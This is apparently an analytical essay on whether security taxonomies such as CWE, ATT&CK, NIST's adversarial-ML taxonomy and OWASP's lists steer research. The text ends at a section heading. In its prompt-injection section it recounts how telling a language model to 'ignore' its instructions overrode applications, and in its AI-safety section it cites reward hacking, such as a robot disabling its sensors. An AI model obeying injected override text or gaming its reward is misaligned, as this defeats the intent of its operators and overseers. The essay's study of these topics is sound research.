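In *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, first posted in November 2018, Claudio Canella and colleagues arranged the known attacks in a tree, according to what makes the processor discard its work and which component or kind of fault is involved. They investigated the branches that had no known attack and found six attacks that others had overlooked. This is better evidence that a taxonomy can reveal gaps than the introduction to *Sponge Examples* is, because the new attacks filled empty places in the tree. But Canella and colleagues were using their own taxonomy, and it did not start the rush of research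 on these attacks, which had begun ten months earlier.

In *A case for establishing a common weakness enumeration for hardware security*, published in Help Net Security, Arun Kanuparthi and Hareesh Khattri of Intel argued for a public taxonomy because hardware researchers lacked a standard one for sharing information and techniques. They expected it to help researchers communicate, concentrate on "systemic issues" and bring in newcomers. They did not claim that anyone had missed a flaw because a category was missing, and the discoveries of the previous two years would have made that hard to argue.

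Their article cannot have prompted MITRE's decision either, because MITRE had announced its plans three months earlier, citing Meltdown and Spectre among its reasons. Intel was a partner in the project, so the article advocated work already under way and is not independent evidence that the field needed it.

Before 2024, CWE already had entries that chipmakers sometimes used for Spectre. Constable lists four, the first dating from 2018. None fitted the original Spectre flaw properly. One covers processors that undo a program's security checks, but Spectre can also exploit checks that have nothing to do with security. Another covers resources that programs share, but an attacker can exploit Spectre over a network without sharing any.

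The poor fit mostly affected how companies described flaws. When Intel disclosed CVE-2021-0089, it used a general entry's wording, "observable response discrepancy", which gave customers little idea of the cause. Constable shows that with the new entries, Intel could have said what triggers the flaw and how data might leak. That would have helped customers, but somebody had already found the flaw without the new entries.

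Researchers have kept publishing attacks of this kind since February 2024. No study seems to have compared their number or variety with those from earlier years, so it is unknown whether the new entries have affected discovery.

### Tools that took their targets from CWE

Chip designers describe a chip in code before anyone manufactures it, and mistakes are much cheaper to correct at that stage. Once CWE had hardware entries, academics began building tools that search this code for the listed weaknesses.

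In *Don't CWEAT It*, Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2022) sorted the 96 hardware entries by how a tool might detect them. They judged that 11 were detectable from the code alone, without running it or knowing what its designers intended, and wrote detectors for five of those. Ease of detection seems to have mattered more than importance. None of the five was on MITRE's first list of the most important hardware weaknesses, published in October 2021, although two of the other six were.

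Intel may have influenced both the taxonomy and the research. It gave money for this study, and five of the twelve authors worked there. One of them, Jason Fung, had also signed the 2020 argument for hardware entries, according to CyberScoop. If CWE had never covered hardware, Intel might have supported much the same research using its own list.

Four of the twelve later used MITRE's importance list to choose targets. In *LASHED*, Ahmad, Pearce and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with conventional checks to look for five weaknesses from the 2021 list. They picked those that had a code example on MITRE's website and also occurred in a chip design from HACK@DAC, a contest in which teams look for bugs that the organisers have planted.

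The 2022 study had set aside three of these five weaknesses because detecting them required a simulation or an expert's inspection. The list may have led the group to study harder problems. Language models may also have made those problems easier to study, and if so, the group might have taken them up without a list.

The group left out CWE-1262, which covers poor control over who can change a chip's internal settings. It met their other two conditions, since in 2022 they had built a test for it from MITRE's example and confirmed a case in the same contest chip, but it had narrowly missed the list. In MITRE's *2021 CWE Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2021), experts' votes gave the twelve listed weaknesses scores between 1.03 and 1.42, and the next five, including CWE-1262, scores between 0.91 and 0.97.

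Because the scores are so close, it would be worth comparing later research on the twelve and the five, but one omission by one group is not enough evidence. The group also had a good reason to leave out CWE-1262, since it had already built a detector for that weakness.

Code examples had even more influence on the next tool. In *CWEEP*, Kwan and Tan (2026) began with the 32 entries that had an example in chip-design code, since they needed examples to work out what to search for. They then chose 14, prioritizing weaknesses that were on MITRE's 2025 list and those that were relatively easy to implement.

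Their starting point excluded five of the eleven weaknesses on the 2025 list, including both on transient execution. MITRE's code examples in CWE-1421 are short programs that run on a processor, not descriptions of the processor itself. A tool that looks for simple patterns in design code would probably have struggled with transient execution anyway, because it often results from several unrelated features working together. Even so, the form of an entry's examples helped determine whether the entry was considered for this tool.

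Most of the examples that Kwan and Tan used came from the contest series that includes HACK@DAC, and they tested their tool partly on two of the contest chips. MITRE's *News & Events* (2024) records that ten such examples entered CWE in February 2024, in the same release as the four transient-execution entries. The contest organisers' choice of bugs may therefore have influenced the catalogue, the tools and the tests of how well those tools work.

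Chen, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *HardSecBench*, relied on the catalogue most heavily. To test whether language models write secure hardware code, they had a model turn the definitions of 76 CWE entries into short scenarios, and then expanded these into 924 tasks. The benchmark therefore could not include a weakness that had no CWE entry, however dangerous it was.

These papers are better evidence than a sequence of dates because their authors say how they made their choices. They show that CWE helped researchers choose targets within a project, but not what the researchers would have chosen without it. The contest's planted bugs, for example, would still have existed and might have led to similar tools. The papers also do not show that hardware security as a whole shifted towards listed weaknesses, since four tools with overlapping authors are a small and selective sample.

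### The importance list as a record of research

The list that Kwan and Tan used was partly based on research. In 2021 few CVE records had links to hardware entries, so MITRE relied on expert votes. For MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025), a working group also collected 4,112 records from CVE, company advisories and academic papers. Only 478 described hardware flaws in enough detail to classify. MITRE combined those counts with ratings from 18 experts.

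| Status | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| On both lists (5) | Poor isolation of shared resources; unprotected debugging interfaces; software with too much control over hardware; overlapping memory protections; physical side channels |
| 2021 only (7) | Changeable lock settings; missing locks; secrets exposed during debugging; secrets left behind when power or debugging modes change; risky cryptography; unprotected start-up code; firmware that nobody can update |
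| 2025 only (6) | Data left behind before reuse; debugging modes that override locks; voltage and clock tampering; poor control of internal settings; two kinds of transient-execution leak |

Three of the six newcomers had narrowly missed the 2021 list. The two transient-execution weaknesses had no entries then. Research on them began in 2018, they received entries in 2024, and they joined the list in 2025, by which time the field was already well established.

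The lists are a poor guide to changes in danger or research attention because MITRE changed its method. Seven weaknesses dropped out, including four that experts still rated highly but that rarely appeared in the data. MITRE suggests that few people may report these four yet, or that designers may fix them before a chip goes on sale. LASHED covers five weaknesses, including three of these four.

MITRE recommends the 2025 list to security researchers, among others, as a guide to "weaknesses that require investigation". If more of them follow it as Kwan and Tan did, the list will prompt some of the papers that help decide its next edition. But the working group also used the label "Gap" for hardware flaws that fitted no entry, which shows that people were still finding flaws outside the catalogue's classes.

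CWE-1461, which MITRE added in October 2026, would allow a cleaner test. It covers security problems that arise when a finished chip behaves differently from its simulation. MITRE describes the entry as filling a coverage gap. Engineers have been writing about such mismatches since at least 1999, so the subject predates the entry. But few researchers can have published in response to the entry yet, so somebody could record the current level of research and compare it with the next few years. They would also need to track a similar weakness without an entry, in case interest in chip security was rising generally.

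### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, by contrast, got its name almost immediately. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that users could override the instructions in applications built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, by telling the model to ignore them. On 12 September the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection. Preamble, a security company, later disclosed that it had privately reported the problem to OpenAI in May.

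Academic papers soon followed. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published *Ignore Previous Prompt* in November 2022, and Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in February 2023.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Preamble reports the attack to OpenAI |
| September 2022 | Goodside demonstrates it in public and Willison names it |
| November 2022 | Perez and Ribeiro publish an academic study |
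| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe the indirect form |
| August 2023 | OWASP puts prompt injection first in its first list for language-model applications |
| January 2024 | NIST covers it in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy |
| July 2024 | MITRE includes it as an example under existing CWE entries |
| November 2024 | MITRE gives it an entry of its own, CWE-1427 |

The name came early enough to influence nearly all the academic research, but the taxonomy entries did not. OWASP's list is the most plausible influence among them because it appeared before most of the papers. In Iyer and colleagues' count, hijacking, the group that includes most prompt injection, began to rise at about the time OWASP's list appeared. Without a good baseline from before August 2023, nobody can tell whether the list changed the trend. The trend could equally be due to ChatGPT, which came out in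 November 2022, and the spread of agents.

The taxonomies also had some of the same authors, so their dates are not independent. MITRE's partners set up a working group in 2024 to find gaps in CWE's coverage of AI. One member, Alie Fordyce, also co-wrote NIST's 2025 edition with Vassilev and colleagues. An attack may appear in several taxonomies within a year partly because a few people worked on more than one of them.

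CWE-1427 has had modest use as a label for prompt injection. Anyone classifying a real flaw can use MITRE's *CWE-1427*. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident centre, CIRCL, lists 29 vulnerability records that refer to it, including one from November 2026. The number of prompt injection flaws in CVE is probably higher, because people can file them under other CWE entries. *Prompt Injection*, a guide on a personal website, matches the attack to six entries, including two older ones on command injection and code injection.

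### When a name suggests the wrong remedy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in a December 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads defenders. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what should come next.

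The NCSC feared that people who expected an equivalent fix would trust filters too much and give AI systems more access than was safe. It advised them to assume that some attacks would succeed and to limit what a compromised system could do.

MITRE titled CWE-1427 "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", following the pattern of its entry on command injection. This wording may encourage the same expectation by suggesting that a proper way to neutralise the input exists.

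The NCSC made a reasoned case but did not measure whether people who know the name defend their systems worse. The analogy does not inevitably lead people into the mistake. Within days of naming the attack, Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but did not know how to beat prompt injection reliably.

The analogy may have influenced research on defences, perhaps usefully. In *StruQ* (2024), Sizhe Chen and colleagues trained language models to receive instructions and data through two separate channels, an approach they called "structured queries". This closely resembles the remedy for SQL injection. They might have thought of it without the name "prompt injection", since separating instructions from data is a natural response to the problem. If the name did help, it changed how researchers studied the problem, but not necessarily the share of papers about it.

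### What NIST added, and when

NIST's taxonomy has changed a good deal since the 2019 draft, which mostly covered classifiers. The 2023 edition, published in January 2024, added a separate part on generative AI and a new attacker goal, "abuse". The 2025 edition renamed that goal "misuse" and added a section on agents and a numbered index of attacks.

| Addition | Early public research | First NIST version to cover it | Delay |
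|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 2017 | Draft of October 2019 | About two years |
| Energy-latency attacks | June 2020 | 2023 edition | About three and a half years |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | 2023 edition | 16 months |
| A section on agents | February 2023, with indirect prompt injection | 2025 edition | About two years |

In each case the research came first, as one would expect from a taxonomy based on a literature review. The lengths of the delays partly reflect NIST's publication schedule. NIST published no final edition between the 2019 draft and January 2024, so energy-latency attacks would have had to wait however quickly NIST noticed them.

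The delays make it possible to look for a change after an attack entered the taxonomy. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' yearly counts of energy-latency attacks show no rise in 2024, after NIST first covered them in a final edition. But the counts are small, and research prompted by NIST's January 2024 taxonomy might not have appeared until 2025. Their survey ends early that year, so it can't rule out a later effect.

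## What CWE and ATT&CK show about lists and research

NIST has published too few editions of its taxonomy to show clearly how lists affect research. CWE and ATT&CK have longer histories and many more users. MITRE launched CWE, a classification of the causes of flaws, in 2006. It opened ATT&CK, a classification of what intruders do, to the public in 2015.

CWE and ATT&CK each miss things that the other covers. A criminal who buys an employee's password and logs in with it may not have exploited a mistake in any program, so CWE is little help in studying the break-in, but ATT&CK lists the technique as "Valid Accounts". A researcher who discovers a new kind of programming mistake can propose a CWE entry immediately, while ATT&CK won't cover attacks that exploit it until somebody observes one. ATT&CK also has no record of intrusions that nobody detected or that victims kept quiet about.

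### How MITRE scores the Top 25

CWE contains more than 900 weaknesses, too many for most people to check for. Each year MITRE ranks the 25 it considers most dangerous, and the latest edition came out in December 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) describes the list as a guide for investment, policy and practice. MITRE therefore hopes the list will influence people, though mainly developers and their employers.

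The calculation, given in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), starts from 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. For each weakness, MITRE counts the records that it caused (*N*) and averages their severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. It rescales both figures and multiplies them:

- Frequency: *F* = (*N* − lowest *N*) / (highest *N* − lowest *N*)
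- Severity: *S* = (average CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)
- Score = 100 × *F* × *S*

Multiplying is supposed to keep out weaknesses that are rare or do little harm. MITRE reasons that a weakness does not belong on the list "if developers are not making a particular mistake". But *N* includes only flaws that somebody found, reported and linked to that weakness. A common mistake that few people look for will score as low as one that programmers hardly ever make. The list therefore has the selection bias that Christey and Martin described in vulnerability databases.

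Severity also matters much less than the formula suggests. In *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses*, Cardoso Galhardo, Mell and colleagues (2020) applied the formula to 17,308 CVE records from 2019, which involved 124 weaknesses. The 20 weaknesses with the highest scores were exactly the 20 most frequent, and they included only one of the ten most severe. Across all possible list lengths, the scored list never differed from a list based on frequency alone by more than three entries, but it differed from a list based on severity alone by as many as 23.

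This happens because a few weaknesses cause a great many flaws and most cause only a handful, so *F* is close to zero for nearly everything. Average severities are much closer together. Suppose one weakness has 3,000 records, the most of any, and a severity of 0.6 on the rescaled measure. Another has 300 records and a severity of 0.95. The first scores 60 and the second less than 10, despite being close to the maximum severity.

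Cardoso Galhardo and colleagues proposed taking the logarithm of the count twice before rescaling it, which shrinks the gaps between common and rare weaknesses. In the example, the second weakness would then have a frequency of about 0.84 and a score of about 80, ahead of the first. They also changed how severity is rescaled so that it uses the full range from 0 to 1. One could reasonably argue that a mistake with ten times as many victims deserves more attention, but in that case MITRE could rank weaknesses by frequency alone.

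The 2025 formula still multiplies the two figures without a logarithm, so the criticism probably still applies. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) gives a rough check, because it lists how many flaws of each type are in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps of flaws that attackers have used. Operating-system command injection, in ninth place, has 20 flaws in the catalogue, the most of any entry. Cross-site scripting, in first place, has 7, and cross-site request forgery, in third, has none.

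CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) describes the 25 weaknesses as "the most critical weaknesses adversaries exploit", but seven of them have no flaws in the catalogue. Attackers may have exploited flaws of these seven types without CISA learning of it. MITRE also publishes a ranking based only on exploited flaws. It stops at ten because the weakness in eleventh place had only four flaws, and MITRE (2025) warns that beyond tenth place a single record could change the order.

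### OWASP's survey

OWASP has another way to deal with data that describes the past, which is to survey practitioners as well. Its Top 10 for web applications relies mostly on test results, unlike its newer list for applications built on language models, which relies mostly on a vote. For the 2021 edition of the Top 10, companies that test software contributed results from more than 500,000 applications. OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from those results and the other two from the survey.

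Its reason for the survey was that researchers need time to find a new kind of flaw, and tool makers need more time to build a test for it. Several years may pass before the flaw shows up in test results, but practitioners may notice it sooner.

The survey put server-side request forgery on the 2021 list, which the test results alone would not have done. In this kind of attack, the attacker gets a server to send requests on their behalf. OWASP also counted the share of applications with at least one case of a flaw, so an application with 4,000 cases of cross-site scripting counted no more than an application with one. This reduces the advantage of flaws that automatic tools find in large numbers.

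A survey has its own bias, since people can only vote for dangers they have heard of, possibly from earlier lists. But it breaks the most direct loop, in which testers look for what is on the list and their results determine the next one. MITRE has no such survey for the Top 25, though it has used expert ratings for its list of hardware weaknesses.

### Whether researchers follow the Top 25

Wan, Saxe and colleagues, most of them engineers at Meta, write in *Bridging the Gap* (2024) that most research on using AI to find and manage vulnerabilities addresses only the Top 25. They consider this a problem because the weaknesses in public records may differ from those a particular company most needs to fix. They want researchers to build specialised tools for specific weaknesses and to test general tools on other mixes of weaknesses. Their claim about the Top 25 comes from experience in industry,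 and they give no count of papers to support it.

Even an accurate count could be misleading, because a researcher who picked flaws at random from CVE would probably work mostly on Top 25 weaknesses without having seen the list. In a set of 39,080 CVE records, the weaknesses on the 2025 list account for 28,336 links between records and weaknesses.

A better test is whether researchers pay more attention to the weaknesses that rank higher. *A Survey on Automated Software Vulnerability Detection* (Shiri Harzevili, Boaye Belle and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 67 studies from 2011 to 2022 that used machine learning to find software flaws. It recorded which weaknesses the studies covered and gave the 2021 Top 25 score for those on that list. The table compares some of its counts with the 2025 ranking.

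| Weakness | Studies covering it | Top 25 score, 2021 | Top 25 rank, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-buffer errors in general (CWE-119) | 14 | 5.84 | Not listed |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 6 | 20.47 | 18 |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 5 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 5 | 19.55 | 9 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 4 | 24.90 | 8 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3 | 19.54 | 2 |
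| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 2 | 46.84 | 1 |

The full counts give no sign that researchers worked down the 2021 list, although they seem at first to support Wan and colleagues. Of the survey's 73 mentions of particular weaknesses, 55 (75 per cent) concern weaknesses on the list, but only 11 of the list's 25 weaknesses appear in the survey. Among those 11, the number of studies has almost no relationship with the score (a rank correlation of about −0.05). The counts are small, since only 21 of the 67 studies contribute to them, and one more paper on cross-site scripting would make a visible difference.

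Most of the studies came out before the 2021 list, so its scores cannot have influenced them. MITRE's 2011 list, which was not replaced until 2019, doesn't match the research any better. It ranked SQL injection first and cross-site scripting fourth, so researchers using machine learning could have known for years that MITRE considered these weaknesses important.

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues conclude that researchers have neglected both weaknesses despite their high CVSS scores. But the scores they cite, such as 46.84, are Top 25 scores, since CVSS scores only go up to 10. Cardoso Galhardo and colleagues showed that Top 25 scores mostly reflect frequency, so the survey shows neglect relative to how often people report these flaws, not how much harm a typical flaw does. By frequency, the gap remains, since the two weaknesses now hold the top two places in the Top 25.

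The finding also applies only to machine learning. Other researchers have worked on SQL injection and cross-site scripting for more than twenty years with conventional tools. A student looking for a new problem in machine learning might have avoided these vulnerabilities because those tools already worked well enough.

Cross-site request forgery already had a CWE number when Christey and Martin found that researchers hardly ever reported it. According to MITRE, it accounted for 1,750 links in the data for the 2025 list, or between 4 and 5 per cent of the records. The category existed throughout, so it cannot explain the timing of the increase. Much of the increase probably came from people searching through add-ons for WordPress, a popular program for running websites, where this mistake is common and often easy to check for. Machine learning researchers did not take up the weakness, and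 it does not appear in Shiri Harzevili and colleagues' counts.

### What the datasets explain

Machine learning researchers need thousands of examples of flawed code, and collecting them is slow, so most start from someone else's collection. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies from January 2020 to June 2025 and records which collections they used. The most popular are listed below.

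| Dataset | Studies using it | Programming languages | Types of weakness labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 53 | C and C++ | None |
| Big-Vul | 50 | C and C++ | 91 |
| ReVeal | 30 | C and C++ | None |
| SARD | 28 | C, C++, C#, Java, PHP | More than 150 |
| DiverseVul | 21 | C and C++ | 150 |
| PrimeVul | 15 | C and C++ | 140 |
| CVEfixes | 14 | 27 languages | 272 |

Five of the seven datasets contain only C and C++, languages in which programmers manage memory themselves and often get it wrong. Devign, the most popular, comes from FFmpeg, which processes video, and QEMU, which imitates computer hardware. Neither program builds web pages from a database, so they contain very little cross-site scripting or SQL injection. A researcher who picks Devign to compare results with earlier papers therefore ends up studying mostly other flaws, regardless of MITRE's ranking. Kaniewski and colleagues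 think this need for comparison partly explains why Devign and Big-Vul have stayed in use for so long.

The popularity of CWE-119 may have a similar explanation. One early dataset, VulDeePecker, labels all its flaws with two entries, CWE-119 and a general one for resource management. CWE-119 covers many kinds of memory error, and since 2019 MITRE has discouraged using it for individual flaws because more precise entries exist. It dropped out of the Top 25 in 2025, but researchers who reuse the old data still use the CWE-119 label that comes with it.

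Datasets can also exclude a weakness because of how they divide up the code. Most common datasets split programs into single functions, partly because early language models could process only short passages. A flaw that arises from how two components interact often can't be seen in either one alone. CWE sorts its weaknesses into ten broad groups for research purposes, and three of them have no weakness among the 25 most common in the datasets that Kaniewski and colleagues analysed. One of the three is faulty interaction between components that each work correctly. In total, 555 weaknesses that MITRE allows as labels have no example of flawed code in any of those datasets.

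In many studies, researchers don't choose a type of weakness. *When Labels Are Scarce* (2026), a review of methods that learn from few labelled examples, found 36 studies in which a model only classified code as vulnerable or not, and 10 in which it identified the type of weakness. In the first kind of study, the mix of flaws depends on the dataset. If 80 per cent of its flaws are memory errors, a model can score well overall while missing most of the rest.

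CWE has some influence on these choices. *It Only Gets Worse* (2025) reports that most vulnerability researchers select their samples by CWE type, which they can do even if they ask the model only for a yes or no. In an example from the paper, a detector caught a memory error of type CWE-121 but missed another of the same type in almost identical code that passed data around differently. A dataset with plenty of CWE-121 examples could therefore still lack the kind that detectors miss, and a count by CWE type would not reveal the gap.

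The Top 25 may also influence research by affecting which weaknesses are included in datasets. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) introduced BenchVul, a set of tests built around the Top 25. Most earlier studies had trained and tested a model on parts of the same dataset, which made it hard to tell whether the model could find flaws elsewhere. The study also examined whether artificial examples could help with listed weaknesses that are rare in existing datasets. Here the list determined what the researchers tested. If BenchVul became as popular as Devign, the list could strongly influence which flaws later researchers worked on.

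Unlike the order of the Top 25, the datasets account for the popularity of memory errors, the scarcity of web flaws, and the continued use of a label that MITRE discourages. The evidence is still only a correlation with a plausible mechanism, and researchers who already cared about C programs may have built and chosen C datasets for that reason. But Kaniewski and colleagues found that studies began to use several newer datasets within one to six months of their release, so researchers could check whether the flaws being studied change soon after a popular new dataset appears.

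### ATT&CK and nine years of conferences

Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison between ATT&CK and researchers' datasets, but one study has counted a large number of conference talks. For *Who Shares What?*, Walter, Sauerwein and Woods (2026) collected 9,728 abstracts from ten conferences between 2014 and 2022. Four of these were the leading academic security conferences, which supplied 4,089 abstracts. The others were industry events, including Black Hat and DEFCON, where hackers present new attacks, and two conferences on cyber insurance.

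They first asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to classify each abstract as offensive, defensive or neutral. They then asked it which ATT&CK tactics appeared in the offensive abstracts, and compared the defensive ones with a NIST framework for managing security. For each tactic, they calculated the share of talks in which the model had found it.

Offensive talks covered the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK fairly evenly, except for two that come before the break-in. Speakers hardly ever discussed "Resource Development", in which attackers acquire resources such as servers or stolen accounts, and rarely discussed "Reconnaissance", in which they gather information about a target. Walter and colleagues suggest that speakers may avoid these tactics because they are less technical, and that governments may be better placed to disrupt the markets where criminals buy their tools.

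Academics and DEFCON speakers had somewhat different interests. DEFCON speakers talked more about how to get into a system and stay there. Academic abstracts covered more about avoiding detection and exploring the victim's network, and relatively little about staying in or gaining extra permissions. Neither group gave much attention to moving from one machine to another, which is an important part of many real intrusions.

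The mix of tactics showed no clear trend over the nine years, while ATT&CK went from a new project to a standard reference for companies that defend networks. The four academic conferences also grew quickly, with USENIX Security doubling in size between 2019 and 2021. Research on attacks therefore expanded without much change in the mix of tactics, as we would expect if ATT&CK had little influence on researchers' choice of topic.

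MITRE's changes to ATT&CK during the period allow a slightly more specific test. In 2019 it added the tactic "Impact", which covers damage such as encrypting a victim's files. In 2020 it moved Reconnaissance and Resource Development into the main part of ATT&CK from a separate scheme that few people used. If being in ATT&CK attracted researchers, all three should have gained attention. Walter and colleagues found a slight increase for Impact, but ransomware was spreading at the same time and would have interested researchers anyway. The other two were still the least covered tactics over the whole period. However, the data end only two years after MITRE moved them, which gave researchers little time to choose a subject, do the work and publish it.

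Several problems with the measurements make the lack of a trend less informative than it looks:

- Walter and colleagues also classified the abstracts by comparing their wording with the official description of each tactic. The two methods agreed on 67 per cent of abstracts on average, and on only 52 per cent for "Execution" and "Discovery". Two methods that each picked half the abstracts at random would agree on 50 per cent.
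- Agreement was 98 per cent for Resource Development, but mainly because both methods nearly always answered no.
- By the language model's answers, offensive talks matched the defensive framework better than defensive talks did. The comparison of wording gave the expected order.
- An abstract is short, and many attacks involve several tactics that it may not mention.

The model was much better at the first stage, where it matched human readers on 92 per cent of 264 sampled abstracts. For the tactics, Walter and colleagues rely on averages over many talks, which should mostly cancel out random mistakes but not consistent ones. If the model assigned "Execution" to nearly any description of an attack, that tactic would look popular every year, and a real change could be hidden.

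The count could also miss a change within a tactic. ATT&CK had 196 techniques at the time, and researchers could have moved between techniques under the same tactic without changing its total. The count also could not reveal types of attack missing from ATT&CK, because the model had to describe every attack in ATT&CK's terms.

Another result suggests why ATT&CK might have had little effect on academic research. Only 5 per cent of academic authors also spoke at one of the industry or insurance conferences, so few of them speak alongside the people who use ATT&CK every day. Academics can still read ATT&CK without going to Black Hat.

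Walter and colleagues suggest that conference organisers could invite papers on topics that were rare in their counts, and perhaps accept them more readily. They offer this as a provocation, and admit that nobody knows whether ATT&CK is complete or detailed enough to serve as a guide. If organisers did this, they would be using ATT&CK to steer research, when it had previously been used only to measure it. A paper on Reconnaissance, for example, would have a better chance of acceptance because ATT&CK lists Reconnaissance as one of its main headings.

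### ATT&CK coverage as a score

Companies that defend networks already treat ATT&CK as a target. Security teams often colour in a chart of its techniques to show which ones their tools can detect, and sellers of those tools advertise how much of the chart they cover. A product that detects 150 techniques looks better than one that detects 100.

In *How Does Endpoint Detection Use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (USENIX Security, 2024), Virkud, Inam and colleagues tested whether such scores mean much. They studied products that watch individual computers for signs of an intrusion. Each product has a set of detection rules, which its makers label with ATT&CK techniques. The study compared the rules of three commercial suppliers (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) and of Sigma, a collection that volunteers maintain.

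They found that many techniques could not realistically become detection rules, so no product of this kind could cover all of ATT&CK. Under Resource Development, for example, an attacker might rent a server or register a web address. The victim's software can't detect this because it happens outside the victim's computers. Other techniques look just like ordinary work, so a rule for them would constantly raise false alarms.

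Virkud and colleagues also looked at 37 threats for which at least two products had a rule, and found that the products did not always assign the same techniques to the same threat. Two products that claim to cover the same technique could therefore detect different attacks. One rule is usually enough to mark a technique as covered, even if it catches only one of ten ways to carry out the technique.

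MITRE has tried to discourage people from treating ATT&CK as a scoreboard. In its tests of security products against imitations of real attackers, it has published what each product detected without overall scores or rankings. Vendors have often calculated their own scores from the results and advertised the favorable ones.

Practitioners can reasonably defend coverage charts as useful even if they don't measure security precisely. For example, a chart can show that a company keeps no records of logins and so cannot detect a whole group of techniques. But charts become a problem when a manager asks for the percentage to rise every quarter, because the easiest way to raise it is to write a weak rule for each missing technique.

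This is good evidence that a taxonomy can affect what people work on when somebody rewards them for covering it. But these people write detection rules professionally, and their customers ask about ATT&CK. Academic researchers have less of this incentive, because reviewers rarely ask how many tactics a paper covers.

### Which scheme has moved research more

ATT&CK has led to some research that would not exist without it, such as work on software that labels incident reports with ATT&CK techniques. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) systematically reviews the methods, tools and data used in academic work that applies ATT&CK. Such research adds a subject to the field, but it need not change how much attention researchers give to one kind of attack over another, and the conference counts show no sign that it has.

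The case that CWE shapes research is stronger than the case for ATT&CK, because CWE supplies labels for the data that researchers use. Many datasets take their labels from public vulnerability records, which take them from CWE. Some datasets include only certain CWE types, as BenchVul does with the Top 25. The tools for checking chip designs also took their targets from CWE's hardware entries. In these cases, researchers worked on particular weaknesses partly because CWE had listed them. Elsewhere, CWE's influence is harder to separate from the choice of programming language and the habit of reusing old data. The Top 25 ranking itself seems to have had little effect so far.

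MITRE's change to its counting rules for 2025 may offer a good opportunity to measure that effect. In earlier years, MITRE converted every label to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, so it counted a specific weakness outside the set as a more general one. After it stopped, four weaknesses that the old rules had kept off the list joined it, including two specific kinds of buffer overflow. CWE-269, a general entry for mishandled permissions, dropped off. It had 219 records under the new rules and would have had 633 under the old ones, which MITRE thinks would probably have kept it on the list.

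MITRE's change in counting did not make these weaknesses more or less dangerous. If papers on the four new entries increase over the next few years compared with papers on similar weaknesses that stayed off the list, the list will be a likely cause. To make that comparison, researchers would have to classify the papers by content. They would also have to allow for a second list, published by MITRE in January 2026, of the fifteen weaknesses that came closest to the Top 25. Anyone who reads both lists will know about those weaknesses too, which could make the effect of the cut-off look smaller than it is.

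## Problem lists and risk categories in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers have published lists of problems and said they hoped others would work on them. If lists influence research in any field, they should do so in this one. Many entries on these lists are not attack classes, because AI safety also covers accidental harm from AI systems, but the question of whether the lists shape what researchers study is the same.

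The best-known list is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It describes five problems that they considered "ready for experimentation today". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". OpenAI said in a companion post, *Concrete AI safety problems*, that it hoped the problems would "inspire more people to work on AI safety research".

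The same post admitted that many of the problems were not new. According to Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Amodei and colleagues had surveyed and classified 170 papers to compile the list. They were therefore recording existing research as well as trying to redirect it.

### Five ways for a cleaning robot to fail

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, in which a designer has one aim in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and said how much earlier research they had found.

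| Problem | Example | Earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean | Little |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess | Little |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away somebody's phone because it can seldom ask whose things are whose | Fairly little |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | A sizeable amount |
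| Distributional shift | It uses a method learned in an office on a factory floor, where the method is dangerous | A sizeable amount |

SEI's commenters later asked NIST to mark gaps in this way. If marking gaps draws research to them, research on side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight should have grown most.

At first the list seemed to attract work. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind released the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of very simple computer games for testing AI agents, which covered every problem on the list except scalable oversight. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the game for side effects, in which an agent must get from one place to another without changing its surroundings irreversibly. The game turned a vague worry about vases into a task that could be scored. The same guide, written five years after the list, explains AI safety by going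 through the five problems in turn.

### How the five problems fared

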